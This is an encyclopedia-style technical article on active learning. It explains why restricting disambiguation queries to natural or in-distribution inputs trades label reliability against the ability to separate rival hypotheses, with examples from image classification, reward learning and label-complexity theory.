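# Restricting disambiguation queries to natural or in-distribution inputs

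## Background: rival hypotheses, queries and natural inputs

A system that learns from labeled examples often ends up with several rules that fit all of its labels equally well. A disambiguation query is a request for a person to label one more input, on which those rules disagree. Restricting such queries to natural or in-distribution inputs means allowing only queries that resemble real data: actual records, the output of a model trained on such records, or inputs that pass a plausibility check. The practice belongs to active learning, the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm chooses the examples that people label. The reason for the restriction is that the inputs that best separate the rules are often too strange for a person to judge.

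Suppose every training photo of a cow shows grass in the background, and every photo of a camel shows sand. A classifier that relies on the animal and one that relies on the background would both label every photo correctly. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) use this example to motivate their method in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, and point out that labeling a single image of a cow in the desert resolves the ambiguity. The first classifier predicts "cow" for that image and the second predicts "camel", so a person's label rules one of them out. More photos of cows on grass would not show which classifier is right, and neither would the usual test on held-out photos, because those come from the same source and both classifiers pass.

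In a milder form of the example, the background predicts the label strongly but not perfectly. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine a network that learns to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, and then fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches. If, say, 80% of the cows stand in pastures, the other 20% are already evidence against the background rule. In the strict form, the training labels contain no such evidence, so it has to come from a query.

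This failure occurs in practice. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran a commercial image tagger on photos of cows. It labeled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow by the sea described the water and the beach and did not include the animal. They also trained a classifier on pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras. It misidentified 19% of the animal pictures from locations it had trained on and 41% of those from new locations.

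### Surviving hypotheses and the disagreement region

A hypothesis is a candidate rule that fits the labels seen so far. The surviving hypotheses are those that no answer has yet eliminated, and learning theorists call the set of them the version space. The intended hypothesis is the rule that the people giving labels actually have in mind, here "classify by animal". For a version space V, the disagreement region is the set of inputs on which at least two surviving hypotheses give different answers:

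DIS(V) = { x : h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x) for some h₁, h₂ in V }

If V holds just the animal rule and the background rule, then cows on sand and camels on grass lie inside the region, and cows on grass lie outside it. A query outside the region wastes a label. *Activized Learning* (2011), a theoretical paper on algorithms of this type, explains that as long as V contains the intended hypothesis, any label on which all of V agrees must be correct, so the algorithm can infer it without a query. This condition can fail after one wrong answer from the person, because that answer can eliminate the intended hypothesis. Every later inference then relies on a set that no longer contains it.

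With neural networks, too many hypotheses survive to list, so practical methods keep a handful. Lee and colleagues train one network with several output heads. Each head must fit the training labels, while a second term in the training objective pushes the heads' predictions on unlabeled photos toward statistical independence. They then rank the unlabeled photos by an acquisition score, which estimates how useful a label would be. Their score is the sum of the distances between pairs of heads' predictions, Σ |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|. If one head has become an animal classifier and another a background classifier, photos of cows on sand rank highest.

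### Constructing a query or selecting one

The algorithm can either construct an input from scratch to use as its query or select one from real, unlabeled inputs.

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gave the standard definition of constructed queries, under the name "membership queries". Given a universal set U and an unknown subset of it, the algorithm may name any element of U, and the answer is yes if the element belongs to the subset and no otherwise. In Angluin's poker example, U contains all pairs of hands with no card in common, and the unknown subset contains the pairs in which the first hand beats the second. If the algorithm asks about a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, the answer is no. Poker suits this format well because every element of U is a sensible question for anyone who knows the rules.

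With photographs, by contrast, if U contains every possible arrangement of pixels, almost all of it is noise, and only a tiny part consists of images that mean anything for a given task. Angluin already wrote that in realistic domains, such as X-rays of possible tumors, a system may have difficulty generating simulated images that contain only the features being queried, and that questions in a higher-level description language may work better. Later authors worried more about whether a person could label the images. Cacciarelli and Kulahci (2023), in *Active learning for data streams*, say the main drawback of constructed queries is that a person could not label some of them, for instance a mixture of a number and a letter.

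*Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) distinguishes two forms of selected query by how the unlabeled inputs arrive. In the pool-based form, the algorithm ranks an entire large collection of inputs, the pool, before choosing. In the stream-based form, inputs arrive one at a time, and the algorithm must query or discard each as it comes. Settles presents both as remedies for the problem Baum and Lang encountered in 1992, when their constructed characters turned out to be unrecognizable. He also describes a "robot scientist" that designs and runs growth experiments on yeast mutants, where the label is whether the yeast thrives. Constructing queries works well in this case because no person has to judge them. Choosing experiments actively cut the cost of materials to a third of the cost of running the cheapest experiment first, and to a hundredth of the cost of running random experiments.

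A restriction defines a set of allowed inputs and can apply to either kind of query. A query from a generative model (a network trained to produce new inputs like those in its training data) is both constructed and restricted.

### Three meanings of "natural"

An input may be natural in the sense that it appears in real data, that a model of the data gives it a high probability, or that a person can recognize it. An input can have some of these properties and lack others.

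Recognizability has the clearest definition. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines a valid input as one to which "a human can confidently assign a label taken from the input domain". The paper distinguishes this from realism with the example of a digitally edited photo of a dog, which may look extremely unrealistic and still be plainly a dog. A crude cutout of a cow pasted onto a desert is also an image that no camera recorded but anyone can label, and a person's answer to it would separate the animal rule from the background rule about as well as an answer to a genuine photo.

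Real data can be hard to label. The wildlife frames that Beery and colleagues used are real, but in many of them the animal is blurred, badly lit, camouflaged or half behind a bush. When a frame is too hard, biologists look at an easier frame from the same sequence and work out the label from the animal's movement. Someone who sees only the hard frame might have to guess. So Settles slightly overstates the case when he writes that queries from a real distribution are guaranteed to be sensible.

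Probability under a model is the least intuitive of the three. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, 2024) steered diffusion models, a common type of image generator, toward the images the models assign the highest probability density. The results were cartoon drawings, blurry pictures and blank images, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring an image raised its likelihood. On one dataset of faces, the model's likelihood estimates had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image, so they mostly measured how simple the image was.

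In a high-dimensional space, a model's most probable image can be one that it practically never produces. *StressDream* (2026), a paper on video models for testing robots, describes the standard example, a vector drawn from a Gaussian distribution with D independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest at the zero vector, but samples concentrate in a thin shell at a distance of about √D from it. With D = 10,000, the density at zero is roughly e⁵⁰⁰⁰ times that at a typical sample, yet practically no sample lands near zero because the region around it has so little volume. Restricting queries to samples from a model is therefore quite different from searching for its most probable output.

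Likelihood is a poor test of naturalness. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) concluded that likelihoods alone cannot identify the training set or inputs like it. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) compared 25 image and video generators with human ratings. The raw prediction error, a stand-in for improbability, depended mainly on how complex a scene was, and removing a shadow could lower it even though the scene became physically wrong. The difference in error between two versions of the same picture matched human ratings much better. When Fukiage flipped the eyes and mouth in a face, or mirrored the floor so that shadows fell the wrong way, the rise in error correlated with the drop in ratings at up to 0.84 for faces and 0.64 for scenes. This suggests that a model can help to judge whether an edit has made a particular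 photo less natural, but is much less useful for ranking unrelated candidate queries.

"In-distribution" can also refer to either the training distribution or the deployment distribution, which consists of the inputs the system will meet in use. No training photo shows a cow on sand, but such a photo may well belong to the deployment distribution. Restricting queries to the training distribution would therefore forbid the query that decides between the rival hypotheses. Lee and colleagues avoid this by taking their unlabeled photos from the target distribution, where they expect the classifier to work.

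### Reasons for and against the restriction

The most obvious reason to restrict queries to natural inputs is that people can label them more reliably. A person who sees an unrecognizable hybrid will guess or refuse to answer, and if the algorithm treats a guess as fact, it can eliminate the intended hypothesis. Natural inputs are also more relevant. Two classifiers may disagree about endless patterns of colored static, but labeling those patterns does not help if the system never encounters static. Lee and colleagues make a similar point when they describe the unlabeled target data as specifying which differences between functions matter most.

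Queries about behavior can also raise a safety problem, because asking about a real car leaving the road requires letting a car leave the road. Using records of past accidents avoids this, as does simulating behavior with a learned model. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) stress that their method only has to simulate unsafe states, not visit them. They concede that gathering data to train the model may involve visiting some unsafe states, though one model can then be used for many tasks.

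However, the deciding input may be rare or missing among the allowed ones. If a fraction p of photos show a cow on sand, a random pool of n photos contains none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If one photo in a thousand shows this, a pool of 1,000 contains none 37% of the time, and a pool of 5,000 less than 1% of the time. A rare input therefore requires a larger pool of unlabeled photos, which are often cheap to collect, but one correct label is still enough to decide between the hypotheses once the pool contains the right photo. If the allowed inputs include no such photo, no number of labels can decide between them.

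The algorithm must also find the rare photo. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) found in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* that models pretrained on large datasets do this well. These models needed up to five times fewer labels when they queried the examples they were most uncertain about. The gain came from picking examples such as objects against atypical backgrounds. Models without pretraining gained nothing from this method or did worse.

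### The same choice for reward models

A reward model is a network that predicts how highly people would rate a behavior, and developers use it to train another system. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) applies the ideas of version space and disagreement region to reward functions, which are the hypotheses in this setting.

Reddy and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with the trolley problem, in which a train conductor can divert a train from one group of people toward another. One candidate reward function counts the people harmed, while another forbids diverting the train into anyone. The two agree whenever one of the tracks is empty or the current track has fewer people. If training covers only such situations, the data are consistent with both. A query can distinguish them by putting some people on the side track and more on the current one.

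Their method constructs a behavior τ, a sequence of states and actions, by maximizing

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J is an acquisition score and p is a generative model of behavior. The constant λ sets the strength of the restriction. At λ = 0 the query may be incomprehensible and unlike anything in deployment; a large λ keeps it realistic and may rule out the interesting cases.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. During training it started far from the trap, so real behavior almost never reached it, and reward models trained on that behavior did not account for it. Agents that used these models failed 75% of the time from a new starting point. An agent trained using constructed queries, which covered the trap, never entered it. The researchers had designed this task to favor unrestricted queries. In a car-racing game, where training and test conditions matched,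 the most realistic queries worked best. Both experiments used simulated users who labeled by the true reward function and so were never confused by strange queries. The experiments can therefore show how much information is lost by restricting queries, but they probably understate how much more reliable the answers become.

For language models, the query is usually a pair of responses to one prompt, and a person picks the better one. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes the Bradley–Terry model, the common way to fit a reward function r to such choices. In this model, response A beats response B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). A pair is most useful when surviving reward functions rank it in opposite orders. The responses normally come from a language model, so queries are already restricted to model output.

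Studies disagree about how much an algorithm gains by choosing among such pairs. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* reports consistent improvements over earlier methods. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat fixed ways of choosing responses with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. But *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no advantage over random pairs in online direct preference optimization, which adjusts a language model directly from comparisons, though it tested only one selection strategy. These studies mostly measure average performance over many prompts. Such an average can improve while two reward functions still disagree about a rare situation, as in the trolley case.

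## Can natural inputs separate the hypotheses?

Before anyone pays for labels, it is worth checking whether the allowed inputs include any on which the surviving hypotheses differ.

### Equivalence relative to the allowed inputs

Let A be the set of allowed inputs. Two hypotheses f and g are equivalent relative to A if

f(x) = g(x) for every x in A

Suppose the person always answers correctly, so each label matches the intended hypothesis h*. Each answer then eliminates the hypotheses that disagree with h* on that input. Labeling all of A therefore leaves exactly the hypotheses equivalent to h*. A better choice of queries can produce this set with fewer labels but cannot narrow it further. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (2026), a paper on decision analysis, states the general condition that two candidate parameters are distinguishable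 if some query gives different answers under them.

Lee and colleagues use a version of this definition in which A is a particular unlabeled dataset. They start with all functions whose error on the training distribution is at most a small number ε, and treat two of these functions as equivalent if their predictions match on every photo in the dataset. With n photos and two possible labels, there are at most 2ⁿ equivalence classes, however many functions a neural network can represent. The classes depend on which photos the dataset contains, and adding photos can split a class but never merge two.

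For example, besides the animal rule and the background rule, two mixed rules fit the training photos of cows on grass and camels on sand. One answers "cow" if either the animal or the background suggests a cow, and the other answers "cow" only if both do.

| Rule | Cow on grass | Camel on sand | Cow on sand | Camel on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | cow | camel | cow | camel |
| Background | cow | camel | camel | cow |
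| Either | cow | camel | cow | cow |
| Both | cow | camel | camel | camel |

If the allowed inputs contain only cows on grass and camels on sand, all four rules give the same labels. If they also contain cows on sand, the animal and "either" rules label those photos "cow", while the background and "both" rules label them "camel". A correct label for a cow on sand eliminates the background rule but leaves the "either" rule, which will call every camel on grass a cow and can only be eliminated by a correctly labeled camel on grass.

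### What an unresolved difference costs

Whether leftover ambiguity matters depends on the deployment distribution, P. There are three cases.

- The remaining hypotheses also agree on everything the system meets in deployment. Two classifiers that differ only on colored static are an example. The ambiguity is harmless, and the intended hypothesis counts as identifiable, because the differences that remain do not matter.
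- They differ on rare deployment inputs that the restriction allows. The right query exists, but a given pool may not contain it.
- They differ on deployment inputs that the restriction excludes. If a plausibility filter discards blurred wildlife photos because people struggle to label them, and the deployed classifier still has to process blurred photos, the queries provide no direct evidence about how it should treat them.

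Excluded inputs require a looser restriction or some other kind of evidence.

The error that the ambiguity can cause has a simple bound. Suppose the person has correctly labeled all of A and the system ends up with some surviving hypothesis g. Then

error(g) = P(g(x) ≠ h*(x)) ≤ P(some two survivors differ on x) ≤ P(x is not in A)

The last step holds because the survivors all agree on A. If a filter rejects 2% of deployment inputs, the survivor is wrong on at most 2% of them. If the allowed inputs come from the training distribution and deployment inputs are quite different, the bound can approach 100%, which makes it useless.

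The bound is also useless when A is a finite pool of photos, since almost no deployment photo will exactly match one in the pool. A statistical argument works better. A rival that differs from h* on more than a fraction η of deployment inputs agrees with it on all of n independent deployment photos with probability at most (1 − η)ⁿ. So if a particular rival, fixed in advance, matches the intended hypothesis on a whole pool of 10,000 such photos, then with 95% confidence the two differ on at most about 0.03% of deployment inputs. For a thousand such rivals at once, the figure is about 0.1%. The argument does not directly apply to networks trained on the pool, because they are not fixed in advance.

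These bounds concern how often the system errs, not how much harm an error does. If one deployment photo in 2,000 separates two hypotheses, choosing the wrong one produces 500 mistakes per million photos. That may be tolerable in an app that sorts holiday pictures but unacceptable in a car that has to brake for animals. The error rate can also change with the data. Tamkin and colleagues note that in the Waterbirds benchmark, which pastes birds onto land or water backgrounds, bird and background are mismatched in 5% of training photos but half of test photos. A rule that used only the background would be wrong on 5% of photos like those in the training set and 50% of those in the test set.

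### How large a pool the running example needs

Suppose that one in 2,000 real photos (0.05%) shows an animal against a mismatched background. A random pool of 2,000 photos then has about a 37% chance of containing no mismatch, by the earlier formula (1 − p)ⁿ, and a pool of 10,000 has about a 0.7% chance. A developer needs about 9,200 photos for a 99% chance of at least one mismatch.

Real pools are weaker than these figures suggest, for two reasons. First, one mismatch may not be enough. If half of the mismatches are cows on sand and half are camels on grass, a pool of 10,000 has about a 16% chance of lacking at least one kind, so it may not rule out the "either" rule or the "both" rule. Second, photos may not be independent. Wildlife cameras shoot in bursts, and 10,000 frames in bursts of ten near-copies are equivalent to about 1,000 independent photos, which have about a 61% chance of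 containing no mismatch.

Mismatched photos are far more common in standard benchmarks. At Waterbirds' rate of 5%, a pool of only 100 photos has a 0.6% chance of containing no mismatch. Tamkin and colleagues built Treeperson, a dataset of unedited photos in which the task is to detect people. Its training photos usually show people with buildings or trees without people, but 10% break this pattern. Success on these datasets therefore shows that an algorithm can pick out photos that separate the hypotheses when such photos are fairly common, but it is weaker evidence that the algorithm can do so when they are a hundred times rarer.

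If the correlation is complete, enlarging the pool doesn't help. Lee and colleagues construct training sets with complete correlations, but say they make the problem tractable by using unlabeled target data in which the correlation is broken. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied the "spurious ratio" of the unlabeled data, which is the proportion of inputs on which the wrong rule and the intended rule agree. As this ratio approached 1, the two methods they tested fell to chance accuracy, which is what the equivalence argument predicts.

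### Counting disagreements before labeling

A developer usually does not know which rival hypotheses have survived, let alone how often they differ. To check, the developer can train several hypotheses that fit the existing labels, run them on the pool, and count the inputs on which their predictions differ. This takes computation but no new labels. Someone should then look at any such inputs. Disagreement on photos of cows on beaches points to a real ambiguity about backgrounds, while disagreement on dark, cluttered photos may only show that the networks make different mistakes on hard cases.

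A high count of disagreements can also mislead. Lee and colleagues give the example of a function and its "adversary", which outputs the opposite label on every target input even though both rely on the same features.

A count of zero has at least three explanations. The training labels may already determine which rule is right, the pool may contain no separating inputs, or the trained hypotheses may all be versions of the same rule. Ordinarily trained networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits, so ten of them may all classify by background. They will all label a cow on sand a camel, and the count will be zero even if the pool is full of cows on sand. Lee and colleagues found signs of this problem on a version of Waterbirds in which bird type and background were completely correlated in the training data. Using labels to choose between two ordinarily trained networks gave 36.0% accuracy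 on the worst group of photos, compared with 82.4% for hypotheses trained to differ.

Benoit and colleagues point out that if the intended hypothesis is not among the trained ones, the selection stage cannot recover it, so labeling more inputs does not help. Training diverse hypotheses does not guarantee that the intended one is included. They prove that for a set of m inputs with two possible labels, there can be 2m − 1 hypotheses, each pair agreeing on at most half of the inputs, none of which labels more than half of them correctly. For example, suppose the pool is two photos, both of cows, and three hypotheses label them "cow, camel", "camel, cow" and "camel, camel". Each pair of hypotheses agrees on at most one photo, and none labels more than one correctly.

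This is a worst case, but training more hypotheses brought no meaningful improvement in their experiments either. With one method on Waterbirds, the best hypothesis had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1% whether they trained two or five. Changing the network's architecture or pretraining mattered much more, with the best choice beating the second-best by 10 to 20 percentage points. After a zero count, it is therefore better to repeat the check with different kinds of network than with more copies of the same one. It also helps to add a few inputs known to separate a suspected pair of rules, such as cows pasted onto sand, though this only works for rules that someone has thought of. If the hypotheses agree even on those inputs, at least one of the two rules is missing from the ensemble.

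Rare mismatches make it harder to train the right rival hypothesis. If 0.05% of the photos in a pool are mismatched, the animal rule and the background rule agree on the other 99.95%. The methods that Benoit and colleagues studied favor a second hypothesis that disagrees with the first on about half of the unlabeled data, or on all of it. The animal rule disagrees with the background rule far less often than that, so training can favor some other rival even when the pool contains a photo that would separate the two rules.

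A more demanding check is to search deliberately for a rival. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, start from the fact that a classifier's error in deployment is its rate of disagreement with the true labeling. They train a "critic" to agree with the classifier on source data, which resemble the training set, and to disagree with it as much as possible on unlabeled target data. The disagreement discrepancy is the rate of disagreement on the target data minus the rate on the source data. If the critic achieves only a small discrepancy, the classifier probably has a low error on the target data. This is better evidence than agreement among networks that were not trained to disagree.

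The inference requires assuming that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labeling. The paper states that bounding error under distribution shift is "fundamentally impossible without assumptions". Its critics are linear functions of features the network has learned, so a critic may miss a rule that depends on something the network ignores. In the paper's experiments on image benchmarks, the bound still held in almost every case, even where accuracy fell by as much as 70%.

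The search for disagreement can also fail. Gradient-based training cannot directly maximize a count of disagreements, because the count changes in jumps, so developers optimize a smooth substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that optimizing earlier substitutes, including Rosenfeld and Garg's, can fail to maximize the true discrepancy. Optimizing their replacement produced a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested. A low figure from an older method may therefore mean only that the search missed a larger discrepancy.

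Even a perfect search would have trouble with the running example, because Rosenfeld and Garg's bound includes a term for sampling error. With 10,000 source and 10,000 target photos and 95% confidence, this term is about 2.7 percentage points, more than fifty times the mismatch rate of 0.05%. Shrinking it to 0.05 points would take about 30 million photos of each kind. The critic is suited to finding large blocks of disagreement. For rare disagreements, it is better to look at the individual photos on which the critic disagrees.

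Where raw deployment data exist, researchers can also count how often the hypotheses disagree on the inputs that the restriction removed. If the hypotheses disagree on those inputs but agree on the filtered pool, the filter has removed the evidence of a difference that will matter in use.

### Reward functions that the data cannot separate

With reward functions, some ambiguity always remains, so the question is which kinds are harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a source of data as a function d that maps the true reward R to what an algorithm would observe with unlimited data. They treat the intended use as another function u, for example the function that maps a reward to its optimal policies. The data are sufficient for the use if

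d(R₁) = d(R₂) implies u(R₁) = u(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions. In other words, any two rewards that the data cannot separate must lead to the same result. A reward that the data leave ambiguous is called partially identifiable. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same grouping of rewards, and *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) follows the same order of work: first describe the rewards that produce identical comparisons, then ask which guarantees survive.

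One harmless ambiguity is potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole episode, the added terms cancel except the one for the starting state. If Φ has the same value in all starting states, every episode's total shifts by the same amount, so no comparison between complete episodes changes, and neither does the best policy.

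Transitions that no episode can reach are a bigger problem. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of complete, physically possible episodes leave the reward for these transitions entirely free. In the trolley example, if no episode can begin with people on the side track, no comparison constrains the reward for hitting them. This is harmless if deployment has the same limits; otherwise, it is a case of excluded inputs. If people can also compare fragments that begin in any state, even one that no real episode reaches, the data fix the reward for every transition that the environment's dynamics permit. A simulated fragment that starts with people on both tracks would be such a query. Allowing only real episodes therefore loses exactly the information about rewards for unreachable transitions. Both results assume unlimited comparisons and a particular pattern of human error, with more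 mistakes on close calls. An actual set of recordings leaves at least as much undetermined.

Rewards that fit the training data equally well can favor opposite actions after a small change in the environment. Suppose that stepping on ice makes a robot slip left or right with equal probability, and that the algorithm learns from demonstrations, which depend only on the average reward of the step. An average of 0 is compatible with +10 for left and −10 for right, or with the reverse. If the ice in deployment always sends the robot left, one reward favors stepping on it and the other favors avoiding it. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the dynamics differ, a reward that fits such data perfectly can imply any expected reward in deployment. The result depends on letting rewards vary with the outcome of an action. In this example, comparing a slip to the left with a slip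 to the right would distinguish the two rewards.

For language models, the pairs people compare determine what can be learned from the data. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that comparisons identify utilities only up to a constant shift, and only between items that similar comparisons connect. If people compare poems with poems and programs with programs, the data do not determine whether a good poem is worth more than a good program. A system needs that information if it decides whether to write a poem or a program, but not if it only chooses among poems for a prompt that asks for one.

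Sometimes the obstacle lies in the form of the question, and no choice of inputs removes it. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds that a person prefers option i to option j as

β(vᵢ − vⱼ) + η

where v is the reward, β is how much attention the person gives to the difference, and η is a default leaning. Both β and η can vary from pair to pair. For any candidate reward at all, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly, so more comparisons of the same kind cannot recover the reward without further assumptions. This is a problem for the premise that answers are correct, since the answers may reflect inattention or habit. Other kinds of question can help with ambiguities of this sort. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that preferences alone cannot determine both the mean and the spread of a response's reward, but that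 two added questions about whether the response clears a fixed standard can. The proof covers only prompts and responses that the data distribution can produce, so an excluded response remains unresolved.

### Choosing environments to resolve the ambiguity

When the data are demonstrations, a query can be an environment in which someone performs the task. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the harmless part of the ambiguity "representational", since multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant never changes the behavior. They call the rest "experimental", and suitable environments can remove it. In one of their mazes, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x, which could mean that only x is rewarding or that a square y on the way is rewarding too. Moving the walls so that x is at least 11 steps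 away and y at most 4 shows that the agent prefers y in that situation, so x cannot be the only rewarding square.

If the experimenter can impose any dynamics on the agent, the number of environments needed to recover the reward of d states to within ε grows as log(d/ε). The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at once, to find the best and worst states. The next step is to offer a choice between each remaining state and a gamble on those two, adjusting the odds by binary search. For 100 states and a precision of one part in a thousand, this takes roughly 24 environments, assuming the experimenter observes the agent's complete policy in each.

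These environments are about as unnatural as queries can be, because the experimenter can make them send the agent from one state to any other. Amin and Singh consider such control unrealistic, so they also study an experimenter who has a fixed set of environments and can at best try them all. The photo example at the start of this section had the same limit. On a 10-by-10 grid where the experimenter could only build walls, the best estimate from any single maze had an error above 5, when the largest reward was 10.

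The variety of demonstrations can matter more than their number. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that under a standard model of slightly random behavior, demonstrations in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors determine the reward up to a constant, whereas even unlimited demonstrations in one environment do not. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses multiple tasks to resolve the ambiguity, aiming to generalize to new tasks.

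Developers often don't need to identify the reward function fully. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment in which the best policy under current beliefs is expected to lose the most compared with policies that know the true reward. They prove that if this loss is zero even in the worst allowed environment, the average of the remaining reward functions produces an optimal policy in every allowed environment. Uncertainty about states that no good policy visits does not add to this loss, so the procedure uses no demonstrations to resolve it. The guarantee covers deployment only if the allowed set contains the environments the system will face.

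Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied what happens when training includes few or no environments that separate the intended goal from a rival one. In one task, a mouse should reach a piece of cheese that usually lies in the top left corner of a maze, and the rival goal is to reach that corner. They call a maze "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the rival goal does badly by the intended one, as can happen when the cheese lies elsewhere. Ordinary training produced policies that pursued the wrong goal unless distinguishing mazes made up about 10% of training mazes in two of the three tasks and about 1% in the third. Training on average reward barely penalizes a policy that fails in one maze out of a thousand, whereas one correct label can eliminate a hypothesis.

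Methods that sought out the mazes where the policy fell furthest short still worked when a much lower proportion of mazes were distinguishing. When none were, a method that could only replay existing mazes had no distinguishing mazes to replay more often. A method that edited mazes could still instill the intended goal if its edits could move the cheese out of the corner. The paper assumes that the reward signal is reliable in the edited mazes. For a disambiguation query, the corresponding assumption is that a person can still label the edited input correctly.

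## How many extra labels the restriction costs in theory

Even when the allowed inputs can separate the hypotheses, the restriction may increase the number of labels needed, because it may exclude the most informative query. Learning theorists study this by comparing a learner that may construct any query with one that may select only from a pool drawn at random from the deployment distribution. Both must find a hypothesis with deployment error at most ε. The comparison must count labels and unlabeled examples separately, since a pool learner can often save labels by searching a larger pool. Unless stated otherwise, the results in this section assume that every label is correct.

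### A threshold on a line

Suppose the inputs are numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and each hypothesis labels x positive if x is at least some threshold w. Let ε be 0.001. A learner that constructs its queries starts with 0.5, then tries 0.25 or 0.75, and each answer halves the interval that contains w. After ten answers the interval has length 1/1,024, so any threshold inside it has an error below ε.

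A pool learner sorts its points and runs the same binary search over them. It can locate w only to within the gap between two neighboring points, so it needs enough points to make that gap narrower than 0.001. With a pool of 7,000, the gap around w is that narrow with about 99% probability, and the search takes 13 labels. The restriction therefore adds three labels and requires 7,000 unlabeled points. Labeling the whole pool would give the same guarantee but take 7,000 labels. Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005), uses this example to show active learning at its best, with the number of labels growing only as log(1/ε) while the pool grows as 1/ε.

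### Points on a circle

A halfspace labels an input x, now a vector of d numbers, according to which side of a flat boundary it lies on:

h(x) = sign(w · x + t)

The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary, and t shifts the boundary away from the origin. If t = 0, the boundary passes through the origin and the halfspace is homogeneous.

For homogeneous halfspaces and data spread evenly over a sphere, the restriction adds almost no labels. *Learning Halfspaces With Membership Queries* (Kelner, 2020) gives an algorithm that constructs each query to split a region of hypotheses consistent with the labels so far. In d dimensions, it needs on the order of d(log d + log(1/ε)) labels to reach error ε. Pool learners, which can query only sampled inputs, need about d log(1/ε), up to logarithmic factors. Both kinds of learner need at least on the order of d log(1/ε) labels.

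The equality no longer holds when the boundary need not pass through the origin. Dasgupta considers points spread around a circle in the plane. One hypothesis labels all of them positive. Each alternative hypothesis uses a line to cut off a short arc containing a fraction ε of the points, and labels only that arc negative. The arcs do not overlap, so each positive label rules out only one alternative. With ε = 0.001 there are 1,000 arcs, and a pool learner has to query about 500 of them, in whatever order it chooses, for an even chance of finding the negative one.

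A learner that constructs its queries can ask about points outside the circle, such as the three corners of a triangle drawn around it. If the corners all have the same label, so does everything inside the triangle. If they differ, the boundary crosses exactly two of the edges, and a binary search along each finds the crossing points and therefore the line. For ε = 0.001 this takes fewer than 50 labels, but no real data lie at any of the points the learner asks about. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) proves that, in the plane, constructed queries need only on the order of log(1/ε) labels however the data are distributed.

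The general obstacle for pool learners is a star-shaped set of hypotheses, in which many hypotheses each differ from a central one on a different input. The star number is the largest possible number of hypotheses around the center. It is 2 for thresholds on a line and infinite for halfspaces in the plane. Wang and Dughmi restate a 2015 theorem of Hanneke and Yang that a pool learner needs labels in proportion to log(1/ε) if the star number is finite, and about 1/ε labels on some data distributions if it is infinite.

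Rules for recognizing cows can form a star too. Suppose each rival to the animal rule fails on one particular rare background, such as snow or a parking lot. A real photo of a cow in the snow tests one rival, while a constructed picture of a cow with snow, parked cars and a dozen other things behind it would test many with a single label.

The number of labels a pool learner needs also depends on which hypothesis is intended. Dasgupta points out that if the less common label covers a fraction q of the circle, random queries find a point with that label after about 1/q attempts, and binary search then finds the two ends of the arc. If a tenth of the points are negative, the first step takes about ten labels. The learner needs many labels only when one class is very rare.

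### Off-center halfspaces in many dimensions

On the circle, a single example of the rare class gives the binary search a place to start. In many dimensions it helps much less. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, study data from a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, with a boundary that lies off-center so that one class has a small probability p. Always answering with the common class already gives an error of p. They prove that to halve this error, a learner with a pool of m points needs about

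d / (p log m)

labels. If p is about twice the target error, this becomes d/(ε log m). Labeling random points costs about d/ε, so choosing from a pool saves little unless the pool is exponentially large in d. With constructed queries, their algorithm needs about

min(1/p, 1/ε) + d

labels, leaving out powers of log(1/ε). The cost of finding the rare class and the cost of learning the boundary's direction add up in the second formula, whereas in the first they multiply.

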